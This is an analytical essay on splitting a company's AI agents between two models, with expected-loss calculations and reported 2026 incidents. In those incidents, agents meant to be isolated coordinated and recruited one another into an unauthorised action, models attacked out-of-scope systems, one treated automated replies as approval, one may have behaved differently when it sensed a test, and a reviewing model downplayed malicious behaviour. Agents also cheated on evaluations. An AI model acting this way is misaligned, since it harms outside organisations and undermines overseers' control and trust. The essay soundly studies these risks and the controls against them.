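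### The strong partner and the independent one

The insurer wants a second model that is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first, but accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. A weaker model's mistakes may be more independent, but it will also be wrong more often when the strongest model is right.

The table compares three models that could be paired with the 95% model, again on claims that the insurer must approve or reject. It uses the correlations that leading judges had with each other and with open models.

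| Second model | Accuracy | Correlation | Corrects a mistake | Objects wrongly | Reviews per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 94% | 0.42 | 2.5% of claims | 3.5% | 2.4 |
| Open model, slightly weaker | 92% | 0.07 | 4.2% | 7.2% | 2.7 |
| Open model, much weaker | 80% | 0.07 | 3.4% | 18.4% | 6.4 |

Even the much weaker model catches more mistakes than the leading one, but staff would have to review more than a fifth of all claims to find them. The slightly weaker open model catches the most and needs only a little more review for each correction. Giving up 2 points of accuracy for that much independence would be a good trade, but giving up 14 would be worthwhile only if reviews were cheap and mistakes were very expensive.

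When firms pursue the same people, using accurate models can matter more than using models that make different errors. In another part of their hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues used human ratings to judge the applicants hired in each market. Firms hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models from five developers. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, but that model was chosen at random, so the simulation doesn't show how they would have done if they had all used the best one.

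The slightly weaker open model in the table may be hard to find. The low correlation of 0.07 came from open judges that were mostly less accurate than the leading ones. If an open model matched the leading judges' accuracy, its errors would probably become more like theirs. The insurer would have to measure the overlap again whenever either model changed, because an upgrade that made the second model more accurate could also make it a less useful check on the first.

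## A company that splits its agents between two models

A company can count its models' routine mistakes by testing them on old cases, but the faults its agents share are too rare to count this way. The example of a hypothetical wholesaler can illustrate how much damage a shared fault would have to do to justify splitting agents between two models.

The wholesaler's agents make a million decisions a year about suppliers' invoices, and each wrong decision costs $20. All the agents run on the strongest model. The second model is 3 percentage points less accurate. If the wholesaler moves 30% of the work to the second model, that model will make 9,000 more mistakes on those 300,000 decisions than the strongest model would have, which costs $180,000 a year.

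A standby can cover outages and the loss of a provider. The split is therefore worth its $180,000 cost only if it prevents at least that much in losses from faults that leave the agents running but make them do the wrong thing. For instance, an update might make a model approve any invoice that looks official.

### When damage is proportional

Let q be the probability that a model develops a common fault in a given year. Suppose it is 2% for both models. Let r be the probability that both are at fault together, and K the damage when all agents are affected. After the split, three things can go wrong:

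| | Probability | Share of agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model is at fault | q − r | 70% |
| Only the second model is at fault | q − r | 30% |
| Both are at fault | r | 100% |

With one model, the expected damage is qK a year. If damage is proportional to the share of agents affected, the expected damage after the split is

0.7K(q − r) + 0.3K(q − r) + rK = qK.

As with the insurer's outages, splitting leaves the average unchanged, whatever the value of r.

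Splitting the agents does narrow the spread of outcomes. Suppose K is $50 million and the two models' faults are independent. With one model, the wholesaler has a 2% chance of losing $50 million. With two, it has about a 2% chance of losing $35 million, about a 2% chance of losing $15 million, and a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing the full $50 million. The standard deviation falls from $7.0 million to $5.3 million. A company with large reserves has little reason to pay for that reduction. The split is worth more if a $50 million loss would bankrupt the wholesaler and a $35 million loss wouldn't, but then the damage is not proportional to the dollars lost.

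### When damage grows faster

Damage can grow faster than the share of agents affected if agents approve each other's work. Suppose one agent prepares each payment and another approves it, and a payment goes astray only if both have the fault. If the wholesaler pairs its agents at random and a share *a* of them has the fault, both agents have it in *a*² of the pairs. A fault in the first model then sends 49% of payments astray, and a fault in the second sends 9% astray.

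With damage proportional to a², the split saves

qK − [0.49K(q − r) + 0.09K(q − r) + rK] = 0.42K(q − r).

The 0.42 (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) is the share of pairs with one agent from each model. A fault in only one model can't get a bad payment past these pairs.

The split breaks even when this saving equals $180,000. If faults are independent, r is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, and the break-even K is about $22 million. If half of each model's faults are shared, r is 1% and the break-even K is about $43 million. If all faults are shared, r equals q, so the saving is zero and the split never breaks even.

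Ordinary mistakes can't do $22 million of damage here, because at $20 each they would cost $20 million even if every decision went wrong for a whole year. The split can pay for itself only if a fault could cause another kind of harm, such as letting through 5,500 forged invoices for $4,000 each.

The wholesaler can benefit more from the same split by never pairing two agents that both run on the second model. This raises the share of mixed pairs from 42% to 60% and, if faults are independent, lowers the break-even K to about $15 million, without reducing accuracy any further.

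A limited capacity to recover has a similar effect. Suppose the wholesaler's staff can redo 40% of the agents' work by hand, and only failed work beyond that does lasting damage. They can then redo all the work lost to a fault in the second model. A fault in the first leaves 30% of the work undone, and a fault in both leaves 60%. The first model's fault therefore does half as much damage as a total failure, and the split breaks even at a K of about $18 million.

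A failure that affects every agent may also do disproportionate harm, because no unaffected agents remain to expose it. If 70% of agents start approving forged invoices, the other 30% may still reject some from the same supplier, which may lead someone to investigate.

The result depends heavily on how damage grows:

| Damage grows | Damage at 30% affected | Damage at 70% affected | Saving from the split | Break-even K, independent faults |
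|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because one agent is enough | K | K | −K(q − r) | never |
| In proportion | 0.30K | 0.70K | 0 | never |
| With the square | 0.09K | 0.49K | 0.42K(q − r) | $22 million |
| With the cube | 0.03K | 0.34K | 0.63K(q − r) | $15 million |
| Only when all agents are affected | 0 | 0 | K(q − r) | $9 million |

The cube would apply if three agents had to approve each payment. In the top row, the split makes things worse.

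### How the gap and the share change the result

If the gap in accuracy is g and the share of work moved is s, the extra mistakes cost $20 million × g × s. With damage growing as the square, the saving is 2s(1 − s)K(q − r). Setting the two equal gives

K = $10 million × g / [(1 − s)(q − r)].

For independent faults, the break-even values are:

| Share of work moved | 1-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
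|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | $17 million | $28 million |
| 30% | $7 million | $22 million | $36 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $31 million | $51 million |

All of these nearly double if the models share half their faults, and roughly double if q is 1% instead of 2%. The wholesaler can measure the gap but can only guess at q, because a fault that occurs once in 50 years leaves no record to count.

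Moving the first few agents gives the most protection for the money. Each further 1% of the work costs the same $6,000 but adds less protection than the one before, and beyond an even split it takes protection away. The best share to move is

s = ½ − $5 million × g / [K(q − r)].

With a 3-point gap and independent faults, the wholesaler should move 35% if K is $50 million, 15% if K is $22 million, and nothing if K is below about $15 million.

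### Noticing a fault sooner

A second model can also help a company find a fault. Suppose a fault does its damage evenly over the 40 days it normally takes somebody to notice, and comparing the two models' decisions would reveal it in 10. The wholesaler then avoids three quarters of the damage whenever only one model has the fault, even if damage is proportional to the share of agents affected. This saving alone would cover the cost of the 30% split if K were about $12 million.

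But the wholesaler can detect faults without a split by leaving all the decisions to the strongest model and having the second one judge a copy of 2% of the invoices, about 550 every ten days. If the models normally disagree on 7 invoices in 100, this sample will produce about 38 disagreements. A fault that raises the rate to 12 in 100 will produce about 66, too many to attribute to chance. The wholesaler loses no accuracy, and the 20,000 extra answers a year cost $800 at 4 cents each, plus the time spent reviewing disagreements.

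This won't catch every fault. A fault that shows up in one decision in 100,000 will probably never appear in the sample, and a fault that both models share produces no disagreement.

A second developer's model may be more useful when a company has to find out what went wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it played down plainly malicious behaviour. They found no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't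 confident they would have caught it.

### Whether two models share faults

No one has measured r for the models that companies buy. The best evidence comes from 2026 incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions during tests. These mostly show how often single agents misbehave, which is only a rough guide to how often a fault would spread through a company.

The incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated comes closest to a common fault. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an unauthorised action against another company. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the action began, more than 90% took part, though they recognised that it was outside their task. Together, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues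 think a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time, so in this case the damage did grow faster than the number of agents.

About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made both, so the incident can't be used to estimate r for models from different developers, but it is a warning against splitting agents between two models from the same developer. Of the transcripts from agents that used the main message board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If the 95% and 5% figures are about right, roughly 60% of the internal model's agents on the board participated, compared with roughly 30% of Sol's. The difference may be partly due to when each group started.

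The agents also recruited one another. If a company lets its two groups of agents exchange messages, a fault in one model could spread to agents running on the other, much as weaker models in a debate adopt a stronger model's wrong answers. Therefore, r depends partly on how the company connects its agents.

Anthropic's models overstepped too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists an incident in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests, because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the open internet. Similar failures in two developers' models within months of each other probably have some causes in common.

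Some of those causes lie in the tasks. The developers of the test used at OpenAI estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The wholesaler could also give both its models impossible tasks, for example by telling every agent to clear all invoices by Friday when some invoices lack the paperwork for approval. Training methods may be another shared cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports on its *Blog* that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

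Other evidence points towards independence. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a cybersecurity task in July. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

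Two models can't fail together more often than the better-behaved one fails. If the true rates of overstepping were 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, Sol would have overstepped on at most about one in seven of the occasions when Mythos 5 did, so the two models would not share most of Mythos 5's failures.

A gap this wide between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. Most of the behaviour came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI had also switched off some of the developers' safety filters and allowed access to the open internet, and some runs had faulty instructions. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, so the wholesaler's risk may be much lower with either model.

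All this leaves r very uncertain. A company that gives both models the same instructions and access would be unwise to assume independence, and $43 million is a safer planning figure than $22 million.

### Accuracy and good conduct

The calculation has assumed that both models are equally likely to develop a fault. A company would have less reason to split its agents if the stronger model were also better behaved, but a simulation that AISI reported in September 2026 suggests it can't count on that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state which parts of the environment were in scope.

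Astra is clearly more capable than Sol at this sort of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. That may explain part of the difference in their conduct, because AISI can only count attacks that a model is able to complete. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from ability rather than willingness. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

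OpenAI says that in its own broader tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites one set of 54,218 simulated tasks in which Astra got 34 serious flags and Sol got 73, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that not observing failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

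A model can improve on average while getting worse at something a company depends on. The wholesaler should therefore test whether its agents stay within their permissions, separately from whether they judge invoices correctly.

Suppose the second model is better behaved, with a 1% yearly probability of a fault compared with 2% for the strongest model. Moving 30% of the work to it then reduces expected damage by 0.3 × 1% × K, even if damage is proportional, and breaks even at a K of $60 million. Moving all the work breaks even at the same K, so with proportional damage the lower fault rate is a reason to change models but not to use two. If damage grows as the square and faults are independent, the split breaks even at a K of about $20 million.

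### Training predictors to fail on different cases

Companies that buy models can't change how much those models' faults overlap, but researchers have begun to ask whether training could reduce the overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows when a single dataset is enough to train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same case. The results concern simple yes-or-no predictors, not language models.

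If a training run has probability e of producing a predictor that gets a particular case wrong, then k predictors trained on separate data will all get that case wrong with probability eᵏ. This takes k times as much data, so the question is how close to eᵏ one can get without the extra data.

Whether a second model helps depends on where the errors come from, and some come from gaps in the data. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 uses an unusual but honest format. A sample of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing none, and all predictors trained on that sample may reject such invoices, no matter how many predictors there are. With 3,000 invoices the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data helps. To reduce the probability that all the predictors fail together to γ, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to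 log(1/γ).

Other errors come from random choices that the training algorithm makes, and here it does help to train again on the same data. Cohen and colleagues prove this for algorithms with a property called pointwise replicability. Such an algorithm, if it makes the same random choices, gives the same prediction on a case from two different samples with probability at least 1 − ρ. When e is below one half, all k predictors then fail on the case with probability at most

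(2e + √ρ)ᵏ,

for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible samples. If e is 10% and ρ is 1%, three predictors all fail at most 2.7% of the time on at least nine samples in ten. Three separate sets of data would give 0.1%.

Replicability produces variety even though it is a kind of consistency. If the sample hardly affects a prediction, the random choices must account for most of the errors, and each new run uses new ones. But replicability needs a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues conclude that anyone who doesn't need replicability for another purpose should usually collect more data and divide it among the predictors.

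When the amount of data is fixed, training two predictors on half of it each makes both less accurate, but they may both fail on the same case less often than one predictor trained on all the data fails. The proof assumes that one of the available rules is perfectly correct. If none is, the two predictors may go wrong on the same cases even with separate data.

Much of the overlap returns if both models start from the same pretrained model. Suppose one base model in ten always misses a certain kind of forgery and the others never do. If the wholesaler adapts one base model in two ways, there is a 10% chance that both versions miss the forgery, compared with 1% if it adapts two separately trained base models. Two fine-tuned copies of one model therefore offer weak protection against shared errors, even when they answer most questions differently.

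The wholesaler can still give the two models different data, because it chooses what its agents read. One model could judge a payment from the invoice and the other from the warehouse's record of what arrived. A forged invoice would then have to match a real delivery to get past both.

### The case against splitting

Like outages, common faults affect fewer agents at a time but happen more often when a company uses two models. If each model independently has a 2% chance of a fault each year, the wholesaler should expect one about every 25 years instead of every 50. Using two models is therefore worse if a few agents can do all the damage.

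The incidents of 2026 suggest that a few agents can sometimes be enough to cause an incident. The 700 agents at OpenAI were at most a few percent of those launched. If OpenAI had moved 30% of its agents to another developer's model, thousands would have stayed on the original model, more than enough to do the same thing. At AISI, a single agent was responsible for most of the behaviour. If one agent can empty the wholesaler's bank account, splitting adds K(q − r) to the expected damage. If K is $22 million and faults are independent, that is about $430,000 a year, on top of the $180,000 in extra mistakes.

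Using two models also means more work for the staff who monitor them. The wholesaler has to test each model and learn how it behaves, then test again whenever either developer changes something. With the same number of staff, it can give each model less attention. Suppose this raises q, each model's probability of a fault, from 2% to 3%. With independent faults and damage growing as the square, the break-even K rises from $22 million to about $81 million. At 3.4%, the split saves nothing, so a small rise in q can cancel the whole benefit. Nobody knows how much attention it takes to keep q at 2%.

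Investigating a fault is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in their six days, more than twice the yearly cost of the wholesaler's split, and still considered some of their findings provisional.

The wholesaler could spend the $180,000 on controls instead. At AISI, ordinary security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and in the most serious case a person refused to approve the malicious code. AISI has since decided to restrict its agents' internet access, watch test runs as they happen, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. The wholesaler could similarly set spending limits, require a person to sign off on large payments, and tell agents that they may leave an invoice unresolved. Such controls work whether one model is at fault or both are. If they halved the probability of a damaging fault on one model, they would cover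 their cost at a K of $18 million, even if damage were proportional or a single agent could cause all of it.
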